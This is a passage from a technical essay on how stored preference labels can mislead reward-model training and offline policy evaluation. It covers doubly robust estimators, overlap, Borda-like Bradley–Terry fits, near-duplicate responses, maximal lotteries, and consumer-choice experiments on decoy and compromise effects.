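Suppose the fitted model predicts that the first response will win 70% of the time on the pairs the new policy favors, but judges picked it 60% of the time. The correction then lowers the estimate by about ten percentage points. The model's errors average out to zero if the fitted model is right, whatever the weights are, and the correction cancels the model's bias if the weights are right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, which describes the method and predates its use on language models, warns that developers can rarely estimate the propensities perfectly in complex applications such as web search and advertising.

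Xu and colleagues show that their estimator's bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the predicted preferences and one in the old policy's probabilities. If each is off by about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%. Their preference model can take any form, so judges do not have to follow Bradley–Terry. They tested the estimator on movie reviews, where the true win rate was 68.1%, by replacing the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. The error fell substantially as the sample grew when at least one of the two was correct, but when both were wrong it stayed large and barely improved after 800 comparisons.

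Although the estimator is robust, it does not protect against unstable labels. If judges would now choose differently between the same two responses, both the fitted scores and the weighted corrections would still reflect the old choice, and the change could not be detected from the log.

### A pair that nobody judged

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A and C were never compared. Half the logged comparisons come from an old model that produced only A and B, and half from another that produced only B and C. The developer wants to evaluate a new policy that produces A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, so every pair it produces is A against C.

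The fitted scores match the log perfectly and predict that A beats C 69% of the time. Under the definition that Bhargava and colleagues use, the new policy's value would then be 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.31, or about 62%. But suppose the true rate is 40%, perhaps because judges overlook A's length when they compare it with B but not with C. The true value is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, so the direct method's estimate is 18 percentage points too high. More labels on the two old pairs would not reduce this error, which can occur even if every label is stable.

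The weighting methods have no data on this pair, but their formulas still return an estimate instead of an error. Every logged pair has probability zero under the new policy, so every weight is zero and the estimate is 0%. The doubly robust estimator is more dangerous here because its estimate is plausible. With every weight at zero, its correction is also zero, so it returns the direct method's 62%, which the developer may trust more because the estimator is called "doubly robust".

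The developer can catch this by averaging the weights over a large log. The average is 1 when overlap holds, but here it is 0. The developer has to run this check on pairs, because A and C both appear in the log, so checking single responses would show nothing missing.

A fixed reference policy does not necessarily solve the problem. Xu and colleagues weight only the new response, because the opponent is already a draw from the reference. This requires the two logged responses to be independent draws from the same policy. In the example, a quarter of all logged responses are A, half are B and a quarter are C. A policy that always gave A would beat a random response from that mix 52.5% of the time, counting A against itself as an even split. The formula gives 60% on this log, because A was compared only with B. Paired responses are also not independent in logs that pool several models, each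 compared with itself.

### Overlap when responses are long texts

With real responses, overlap tends to be small but not zero. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), so small differences compound. If the new model gives every token of a 500-token response 1% less probability than the old model did, the response's weight is 0.99^500, or about 0.007. With 1% more per token, the weight is about 145.

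As a result, nearly all the weights in the log are close to zero, and the average of 1 depends on rare, enormous weights that a finite sample may not contain. Xiang and colleagues prove that the doubly robust estimator then behaves much as in the example above. The correction is usually negligible and the direct method's error remains, but occasionally one huge weight shifts the estimate sharply.

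Malmir and colleagues track the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 990 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90.1, the average weight is 1, which looks fine, but the effective sample size is only about 12. They also estimate how much of a new policy's output falls where the log has little or no data, and use that share to decide when to skip the offline estimate and run a live test. The same approach seems right for preference labels, with new human comparisons as the live test.

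Overlap can also fail because of how the old model generated its responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias when a method relies on randomness in the logging policy but the policy is deterministic. A developer who always logs a model's single most likely answer would have the same problem, because the log would contain only one response per prompt from that model.

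Overlap is guaranteed in the common case of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from an existing model and keeps the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. The old model could have given any response that is kept. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* shows that, for a given N, a response's weight depends only on how its score ranks among the old model's responses. If no scores tie, a response that outscores a fraction F of the old model's responses has a weight of N × F^(N−1). With N = 4, a median response has a weight of 0.5 and the best has a weight of 4. No weight can exceed N, and the developer can estimate F by drawing more samples from the old model, without knowing the probability of any text.

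For an unrelated new model, Xiang and colleagues compare responses by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. They convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and weight the labeled responses so that together they resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible. A labeled response gets more weight if many new responses lie near it. They start with the average verdict of automatic judges on the new responses, then use the weighted human labels to correct those judges' errors.

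This method replaces overlap in wording with overlap in meaning, and adds the assumption that the automatic judges make similar errors on similar texts. That assumption is plausible for style and tone. It is less plausible for two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ in one digit, because their embeddings may be almost identical while a careful human judge accepts one and rejects the other. Near-copies are therefore a problem for this method, much as they are for fitted scores.

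It is better to ensure overlap when collecting the labels. YouTube shows some users randomly chosen pairs of videos, and *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used that data to predict how changes in ranking would affect a measured property of the recommended videos. Across 100 past live experiments, the predictions correlated at 0.82 with the actual changes. The data recorded reactions to single videos, not preference labels, but random pairing would also fill gaps in a preference log.

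Methods for choosing comparisons efficiently can leave out useful direct comparisons. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) selects the small collection of sets that is most informative for fitting a Plackett–Luce model. If that model is right, comparing A with C directly may waste money once each has been compared with B often enough, but if it is wrong, the developer needs that direct comparison most.

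### What the experiments tested

Bhargava and colleagues first tested their estimators on simulated judges. Each simulated prompt had seven possible responses, and the judges' scores were computed from 16 numerical features. By default, the log held 3,000 pairs. In each of 50 runs, the researchers randomly perturbed the logging policy to create five new policies, estimated the value of each, and measured how far each estimate was from the true value.

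When the fitted model had the right form, the doubly robust estimator that weights by sets did best across the list lengths tested, and the version that weights by lists came second. Plain weighting by lists was worst when judges ranked all seven responses, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways. When the researchers added noise to the features so that the fitted model no longer matched the judges, the direct method became worse than the weighting methods, while the doubly robust estimators held up better. For ranking policies rather than estimating their exact values, the doubly robust set estimator was always among the best methods, as was the direct method when its model was correct.

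These results favor the combined estimator, but they only cover cases where a developer estimates scores badly. They don't cover the failure that matters most for reused labels, where no scores would fit the preferences. The noise distorted the features behind the scores, but each response still had one score, and no simulated judge had cyclic preferences or changed preferences with the comparison set.

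The second test used a real dataset, Nectar. The researchers took 500 prompts, each with seven responses from popular language models. They used Phi3 as the logging policy and mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3 as the new policies, ranging from all Phi3 to all Llama3. Both language models assigned probabilities to the seven existing responses, and the researchers used those probabilities to draw lists of responses.

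For lists of more than two responses, weighting by sets gave the smallest errors, followed by the two doubly robust estimators, which were almost identical. Weighting by lists was worst at every length. The direct method did well for pairs because the two best responses to most prompts were so evenly matched that a constant guess of 50% would have been accurate. The test therefore provides little evidence about pairwise labels, the kind that developers store most often.

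It is even weaker evidence about people. The paper presents its subject as human feedback but does not state who ranked the Nectar responses. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by the dataset's creators Zhu, Frick and colleagues, calls Nectar a "GPT-4 labeled ranking dataset". The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* gives its size as 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, for 3.8 million pairs, since each seven-way ranking yields 21 pairs.

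The judge was a language model, and apparently its ranking of all seven responses also supplied the order within every smaller set. If so, label stability was built into the test rather than observed, because removing C from the list could not change the order of A and B. But Devine (2024) reports in *Are You Sure?* that GPT-4 can rank the same responses inconsistently, and proposes repeating each ranking and training only on responses that GPT-4 ranks consistently.

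Xiang and colleagues come closer to the practical question by using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses from two models. They treated votes on some models as the old log and used them to estimate the win rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo against a fixed pool of opponents, then compared the estimates with the actual votes. They had no access to the models' probabilities, so they trained a classifier to tell old responses from new ones and used it to compute the weights for the standard methods. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Methods that need an automatic judge use a majority vote of small language models.

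| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Matching by meaning | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| One large AI judge, no human labels | 15.3 | 22.8 |

An estimate that is off by one to three points is accurate enough to be useful, and the comparison with the large AI judge suggests that old human votes were still informative about models they did not cover. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with simple word counts, the advantage over the doubly robust method disappeared in two of four comparisons. Results were also weaker on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was off by 8.8 points on average and varied widely between runs.

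This is decent evidence for extrapolation to new pairs in one favorable setting. The opponents stayed the same, so only one side of each pair was new, and the old and new votes came from the same site. If the opponents had also been new, as when a developer compares two new models with each other, the log would have had to cover both sides at once.

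## How learned rewards shift when the compared responses change

A reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses if the log contains more comparisons against one opponent and fewer against another, even when no judge has changed a preference.

### The same judges, a different mix of opponents

Suppose judges compare responses A and B with two opponents, X and Y, but never compare A with B. The first two columns show how often A and B win against each opponent. The last two show their overall win rates in two logs that differ only in how often each opponent appears.

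| | Against X | Against Y | Overall, 80% X | Overall, 80% Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 68% | 62% |

In the first log, A wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of its comparisons and leads B by 12 points, while B leads by the same margin in the second. If X is a typical answer from an old model and Y is one from a newer model, the lead will shift from A to B as a log fills with newer answers.

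A Bradley–Terry fit might seem to protect against this, since it gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. That adjustment helps when A has mostly faced X and B has mostly faced Y. Here both face the same mix, so it favors neither. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. If a share w of the comparisons are against X, then for A

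w × f(r_A − r_X) + (1 − w) × f(r_A − r_Y) = A's actual win rate,

where f is the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a score gap into a win probability. B's equation is the same, with B's score and B's win rate in place of A's. The left side rises with the response's own score, so whichever of A and B wins more often gets the higher score, whatever the scores of X and Y. If A and B appear equally often, the fit predicts that A would beat B 67% of the time in the first log, and that B would beat A 63% of the time in the second.

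The fit cannot match all four win rates because they break the product rule. Through X, the odds of A over B are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, a win rate of 79%. Through Y, they are 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44 to 1, a win rate of 31%. The fit blends the two estimates, giving more weight to the route with more comparisons.

### Reward models as a voting rule

The average win rate against a random opponent is a rescaled Borda count, a score used in voting. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each response.

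The result still holds without equal frequencies if the Borda score is defined against whatever distribution the compared responses come from, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) do in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This version makes the weakness clear, because changing the distribution changes the score. The underlying equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo, but he and several later writers assumed that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The modern result drops that assumption, so it also describes what the fit does when the model is wrong. The reversal that Shirali and colleagues found in DPO is the same effect.

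Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if annotators differ in their tastes but each judges consistently, each annotator contributes to a response's Borda count the share of alternatives they like less than that response. A learned reward is therefore closer to an average percentile than to an absolute measure of quality. When better alternatives join the pool, a response's percentile drops even if annotators value it as much as before.

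Percentiles also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though this hurts the students who need the grant far more than it helps the others.

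Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on all the pairs scored the harmful response higher for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A version of the new method that scored each response by the low end of its range did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The method is useful for finding responses on which judges disagree, but it favors safe choices over divisive ones. Its scores still depend on which responses were compared, because it learns from whichever pairs are in the log.

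Another option is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do this, and that it turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, B beats both X and Y while A beats only X, so B comes first in both logs. However, a 51% win now counts as much as a 99% win. The ranking can also reverse, because a response that beats only X and one that beats only Y would trade places as the mix changed.

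Scores can also change when the model fits the data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if winners and losers for a prompt come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Developers create such data when they take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. Suppose a response makes up 2% of the winners and 1% of the losers, which gives it a score of ln(2), or 0.69. If the developer switches to a weak model that writes this response 4% of the time, the score falls to ln(0.5), or −0.69. The Bradley–Terry model fits both datasets perfectly, but the response has gone from above average to below average because the losing model changed.

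### When judges pick one response from several

Reversals can be more dramatic in larger comparison sets. In the "dog", "cat" and "feline" example, cat lovers split their choices between "cat" and its synonym "feline". Xu and colleagues show how such a split misleads a developer who infers scores from choices.

Suppose 60% of people like responses 1 and 2 equally and like response 3 least, while the other 40% prefer response 3. When people see all three and pick one, the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To reproduce these probabilities, the reward model must score response 3 higher than the others by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, so training steers the language model toward the response that most people like least. If people see only responses 2 and 3, 60% choose response 2, and the reward model correctly scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

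Xu and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They assume two types of response and two types of person, each of whom likes one type of response and is indifferent within it. Let p be the share of people who like the more popular type, q the probability that the original language model produces that type, and n the number of responses in each set. If n is at least 3 and the reward model gives each type one score, then with enough data the trained model stops producing the popular type altogether whenever

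p < F(q), where F(q) = (q − q^n) / (1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n).

F(q) is the popular type's average share of the responses in sets that contain both types. The popular type loses when F(q) is larger than p, the share of people who prefer that type. In pairs, F(q) is always one half, so a type that most people prefer doesn't lose. The paper's simulations use a p of 0.6 and a q of 0.8, which makes F(q) exactly 0.60 for sets of three, equal to the threshold, and 0.66 for sets of four, where the popular type loses. The problem is more likely to affect a model that already tends to write what people like.

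Xu and colleagues then tested actual reward models on the Oppenheimer prompt. They sampled 200 answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, half for training and validation and half for testing. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer from each model, and each query in the second had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in the other 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time with either format, so the simulated preferences did not change.

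The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices in 1,000 test pairs, about as many as any fixed ranking of the two language models could. The one trained on sets of four predicted less than 50%, worse than guessing, because it tended to rate GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The fit fails because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. Under IIA, those shares imply that the GPT-3.5 answer would win 56% of direct comparisons, but it actually wins about 30%. GPT-4 supplied 75% of the answers, so the same fit would have put it ahead if it had received more than 75% of the choices, only slightly above its actual 70%.

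This is good evidence that the fitting method can fail, but it involved no human judges and only one prompt. The researchers report that other prompts gave similar results. They also found that the usual practice, training a reward model on pairs, is much less affected. For reward modeling and DPO, the failures they found appear only with three or more responses per query.

They suggest that a developer could convert each choice into several pairs, though they warn that this may also have flaws. It doesn't help in their three-response example. If the chosen response counts as beating each of the others, response 3 beats response 1 in 40% of all queries and loses to it in 30%, so the fit still puts response 3 ahead by 0.29. Full rankings would solve the problem, as they do for "dog" and "cat", but they take more of the judges' time.

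Some training methods fail even when the comparisons are all between pairs. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration score a response by the probability of its exact text, which favors ideas that can be worded in many ways. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. To match the pairwise choices, inclusive learning makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular idea then appears only 15/(15 + 100) = 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, since there are more ways to write them.

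### Near-copies in the log

In pairwise comparisons, near-copies distort the learned rewards by changing the mix of opponents. A language model often gives the same answer in many wordings, so one kind of opponent can become common by chance. When X and Y are equally common, A and B tie at 65%. If the developer samples opponents evenly, adding three near-copies of X raises the share of X-like opponents to 80% and puts A ahead. Adding three near-copies of Y instead would put B ahead.

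In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define robustness to near-duplicate responses. For any tolerance the developer chooses, there must be some distance such that adding a response within that distance of an existing one changes no score by more than the tolerance. The new response and its neighbor must also get nearly equal scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit does not meet this definition, even if the data contain the exact win rate for every pair.

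Their solution is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In their example, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the third response, the original's weight drops to 0.025 and the near-copy gets 0.395, while the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Similarly, the four versions of X would roughly share the weight that X had alone, and A and B would stay nearly tied.

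To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had the language model gpt-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions about art did. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages with and without the near-copies. The researchers present this as an illustration and say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

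With this weighting, the hard part is deciding which responses count as close. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding and distance measure. The proof also assumes that annotators value nearby responses almost equally, so it doesn't cover a small edit that wins nearly every comparison with the original.

A type of answer may also be common in the log because models often write it. If most future opponents will resemble X, giving X-like responses less weight makes the scores worse at predicting how often a response will win. The weighted fit suits a developer who wants to compare a response with the full range of possible answers. Weighting the log toward the answers of models people use may be better for predicting win rates against those models.

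### Maximal lotteries

Some researchers would give up scores altogether. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But red gets the most Borda points (7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green) because all five people rank it above green. If green were removed, blue would get the most points instead.

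They trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. When the data included only red and blue, standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered "blue". When the data also included green, it produced a model that almost always answered "red". Every comparison was between two responses, so this reversal can occur without the larger sets that Xu and colleagues used.

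A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that a response drawn from it wins at least half the time on average against one drawn from any other set of probabilities. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well against the strongest opposing policy, also aims for a maximal lottery. A method of this kind answered "blue" whether or not green was in the data.

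In principle, this removes the dependence on the opponent mix, because the lottery uses each pair's win rate and ignores how often the pair appears. But the lottery needs a win rate for every pair. In the example with X and Y, it gives B all the probability if judges prefer B to A, but the log contains no comparison of the two. A model that assigns one score to each response would at least supply a guess. A developer who uses a lottery has to collect the missing comparison or train a model to predict it. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, propose choosing new pairs to label by training language models to find comparisons on which several preference models disagree. So far they have tested this only on a small scale with simulated preferences.

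Lotteries are also less stable than the experiment with green suggests. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, so the lottery always picks A. Now add C, which beats A 60% of the time and loses to B 60% of the time. The three responses form a cycle, so the lottery picks each a third of the time. B's chance has risen from zero to the same as A's, although nobody's preference between them has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the mixed output as an advantage because it reflects a lack of consensus, whereas their RLHF model settled on one color arbitrarily, but someone who asks a factual question might prefer a consistent answer.

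Lotteries do not solve the problem of near-copies either. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies have no effect, but that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. For example, if A has all the probability, and a light edit of A beats A 51% of the time and does as well as A against every other response, all the probability moves to the edit.

It is also debatable whether blue is the right answer, since two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers, which can be a virtue, although critics say it rewards blandness. Broad acceptability is a stronger defense of the rule if green is a serious alternative. If green is in the log only because a retired model used to produce it, there is little reason for it to affect the choice between red and blue.

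### Limits of a single score

A reward model scores every response on one scale, so even with unlimited data it cannot match preferences that form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model's internal representation becomes more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no scores could match, and it tends to grow with added detail, which exposes more cycles. On joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

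A model with a more detailed representation can always ignore the extra detail, so with perfect fitting its total error should never be higher than a coarser model's. The increase in error that Dong and colleagues measured probably comes from imperfect fitting, not from the detail itself. A coarser representation gives near-copies the same score, but it also loses any real differences between them.

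Reward models also share parameters across all responses, which can cause a mistake that separate scores would avoid. If every judge prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda count, so a fit with separate scores ranks it higher. Building on work by Ge and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how near-copies can break this guarantee when parameters are shared. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features. One group of judges likes both features equally, and the other group only wants less of the first. With the right number of judges in each group, most comparisons in the log can push the fit toward rewarding the first feature alone. A near-copy of a response might then have 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second. Both groups would prefer it to the original,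 but it would get a lower reward. Ranking two such similar responses wrongly adds almost nothing to the training penalty, so the other comparisons determine the fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists for some more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with a single hidden layer of fixed width and limited parameters. They can restore the guarantee for weighted sums by controlling which responses judges compare, so that the differences between paired responses are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. Even then, the reward may contradict a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

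A developer could aim for such a balance when collecting new labels, but would have to show judges artificial pairs as well as those that models naturally produce. With stored labels, the developer can only reweight the existing pairs, which cannot add a direction missing from all of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the learning algorithm instead. The resulting rankings contradict unanimous and majority preferences less often, but the method works only for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features.

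## Experiments on consumer choice

A reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses even when every judge is consistent. Whether judges are consistent is a separate question, which marketing researchers have studied since the early 1980s by asking people to choose between two products while varying the other products on offer.

Most of these experiments show different sets to different groups of people, so they measure shifts in a population's choices. Differences in taste alone can't raise an existing option's share when another option is added, so researchers in this field put great weight on such increases, which they call failures of regularity.

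### The attraction effect

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $1.80 and was rated 40. Nobody has a reason to buy the third beer, since the first costs the same and is better. The third beer is a decoy, the first is its target, and the $2.60 beer is the competitor.

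Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9 points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoys themselves. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Regularity failed in 18 of 24 comparisons. The gain averaged 13 points when the decoy was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute, as with the third beer, but only 4 points when it was worse on the stronger one. Making a decoy even worse on the target's weaker attribute brought no further gain. This result counts against the simplest explanation, that a very bad decoy makes the gap between the other two options look small.

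Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from the same sets without the decoys, which is close to asking an annotator for the same label twice. Excluding the few cases where a student picked a decoy, 432 of 541 choices, or about four in five, were the same both times. Of the 109 that changed, 69 favored the target only when the decoy was present and 40 favored it only when the decoy was absent. Much of the change was therefore probably ordinary inconsistency, and the decoy accounts for the difference of 29 choices, about 5% of the total. Huber and colleagues suspected that this understates the effect, because some students may have repeated their earlier answers.

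Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for a choice they could defend, and that an option is easy to defend when it plainly beats another. He tested this on 372 students, some of whom believed their choices were confidential, while others expected classmates to evaluate their choices and perhaps ask for reasons. Across both groups, a $1.90 beer had a 31% share against a single competitor, 43% when the set also included a beer it dominated, and 19% when the added beer favored the competitor instead. The difference in share between the two three-option sets, averaged across the beers and cars he tested, was 17 points larger among students who expected evaluation.

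Simonson also estimated the effect on what is effectively a reward model's scale, by fitting Luce's formula with a score for each product's attributes and a bonus for dominating another product in the set. The bonus was 1.17, which means a product with it would be chosen over an otherwise equal one 76% of the time. The bonus was 1.61 for students who expected to justify their choices, and annotators whose labels a supervisor reviews are in much the same position.

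### The compromise effect

Simonson also found that options do better when they are in the middle. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was 17.5 points higher on average when it was between two others. In his test with calculator batteries, every group could buy the same two batteries, but some groups also saw a third marked as unavailable. The table gives the shares. Each group had between 119 and 126 students.

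| Unavailable battery on display | Lasts 12 hours, 2% risk of corrosion | Lasts 14 hours, 4% risk of corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% |
| 10 hours, no risk | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

The two available batteries are the same in every row and nobody could choose the third, yet the majority preference reversed, which is a direct failure of label stability. In Simonson's fitted model, being the middle option added 0.63 to a battery's score, enough for it to win 65% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Expecting to justify the choice made no clear difference in this experiment.

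*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reported 22 experiments, each with 100 to 220 participants. In one, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When another group could also choose a $470 camera, 22% chose the $170 camera, 57% the $240 camera and 21% the $470 camera. The cheapest camera lost the most share, although if people had fixed tastes, the $470 camera should have drawn buyers mainly from the $240 model, the one most like it. The result held when participants first looked through five cameras, including these three, so they were probably not using the $470 model to learn what the market offered.

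Simonson and Tversky explain the effect with loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a disadvantage than to an advantage of the same size. In their model, people measure each attribute from the worst level in the set, and each further improvement counts for less than the one before. Suppose three cameras score 0, 1 and 2 on quality and 2, 1 and 0 on cheapness, and the value of each advantage is the square root of its size. If only the middle and highest-quality cameras are on offer, the worst quality is 1 and the worst cheapness is 0, so each camera has one advantage of size 1 and they tie. Adding the cheapest camera lowers the worst quality to 0. The middle camera then has two advantages of size 1, worth 2 in total, while the highest-quality camera has one advantage of size 2, worth 1.41. People now prefer the middle camera, although neither of the original two has changed.

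### Trade-off contrast and background contrast

A choice between a better product and a cheaper one depends on whether the extra quality is worth the extra money. Simonson and Tversky hypothesized that people judge this partly by how much extra quality costs in the other options they see, an effect called trade-off contrast. The attraction effect is the extreme case, because the target offers more quality than the decoy at the same price or a lower one.

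The effect also occurs when the added option is a reasonable choice. In a test with gasoline, 68% of people chose 90-octane fuel at $1.08 a gallon over 93-octane at $1.21. When 87-octane at $1.01 was also available, 88% of those who chose one of the original two picked the 90-octane. Moving from 87 to 90 costs 7 cents, while moving from 90 to 93 costs another 13, so the 93-octane looks like a bad deal by comparison. Simonson and Tversky expected this milder form to be more common in everyday life. It produced no statistically clear failures of regularity, so a study that tested only for such failures would miss it.

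Options seen in an earlier choice can also make a current option look better or worse by comparison. Simonson and Tversky call this background contrast. This finding bears most directly on pairwise labels because the effect can occur when only two options are shown.

In one experiment, two groups chose between a computer with 640K of memory for $1,000 and one with 720K for $1,200. The groups differed only in a single choice they had made beforehand. Extra memory was very expensive in the first group's earlier choice (600K for $650 or 620K for $950) and looked cheap in the second group's (740K for $1,250 or 1,200K for $1,350). A majority of the first group (62%) then chose the 720K computer, compared with 32% of the second.

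The effect also appeared with several other products and different background pairs. The table shows how many people chose the option with more of the attribute listed in the first column, depending on how expensive that attribute had been in their earlier choices.

| Final choice | After expensive upgrades | After cheap upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Computer memory, three earlier choices | 52% | 18% |
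| Computer memory, one earlier choice | 62% | 32% |
| Computer memory, different background pairs | 80% | 40% |
| Paper towel quality | 72% | 50% |
| Dental insurance coverage | 50% | 21% |
| Dental insurance coverage, different background pairs | 70% | 42% |
| Gift coupons instead of cash, three earlier choices | 53% | 27% |

The differences are large, between 22 and 40 points, and three earlier choices had about the same effect as one. With computers, a shopper who has just seen memory at $4 per K might reasonably infer from that price that $2 is a bargain.

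That defense is harder to make for the gifts, which combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. Participants knew that one of them would receive a gift they had chosen. One more coupon always cost $10 in the final pairs, but it had cost either $15 or $5 in the earlier pairs. A coupon buys the same book whatever the earlier price was, so that price gave people no obvious reason to value the coupon differently.

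Another possible explanation is that the earlier pairs covered a wider range of values, which made differences in the final pair look small. Simonson and Tversky point to a 1983 experiment by Huber and Puto that varied the range and the exchange rate separately. The exchange rate changed people's choices, but the range had no significant effect.

Simonson and Tversky model trade-off contrast as a weighted average of a person's prior exchange rate and the average rate among the options being considered. Suppose a buyer would normally pay up to $2 per K of memory and gives the observed rate a weight of one quarter. After seeing memory at $4 per K, the buyer will pay up to 0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $4 = $2.50. After seeing it at $0.50, the buyer will pay only up to about $1.63. The buyer would therefore accept an upgrade at $2 per K in the first case but not in the second.

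Language model responses that give more information usually take longer to read. Suppose an annotator compares a 100-word answer with a 150-word answer that adds one useful fact. If earlier tasks included answers that took 300 extra words to add a fact, 50 extra words may seem reasonable. If earlier answers added a fact in ten words, the same 150-word answer may seem padded. Assigning tasks in random order would keep earlier tasks from systematically favoring particular pairs within a log, but the whole log would still reflect the trade-offs typical of the models in use when annotators labeled it.

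This application goes well beyond the evidence. In Simonson and Tversky's experiments, participants made the final choice soon after the background, in questionnaires that took no more than 25 minutes, so the results cannot show how long the effect lasts. The experiments also used short descriptions with obvious trade-offs. Experiments on annotators are needed to test whether earlier tasks have a similar influence on people who read and judge text.

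### Cycles in choices between two gambles

Tversky's 1969 experiment also tested pairs, but it varied the option each gamble was compared with instead of the background. He made five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Participants saw the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to notice.

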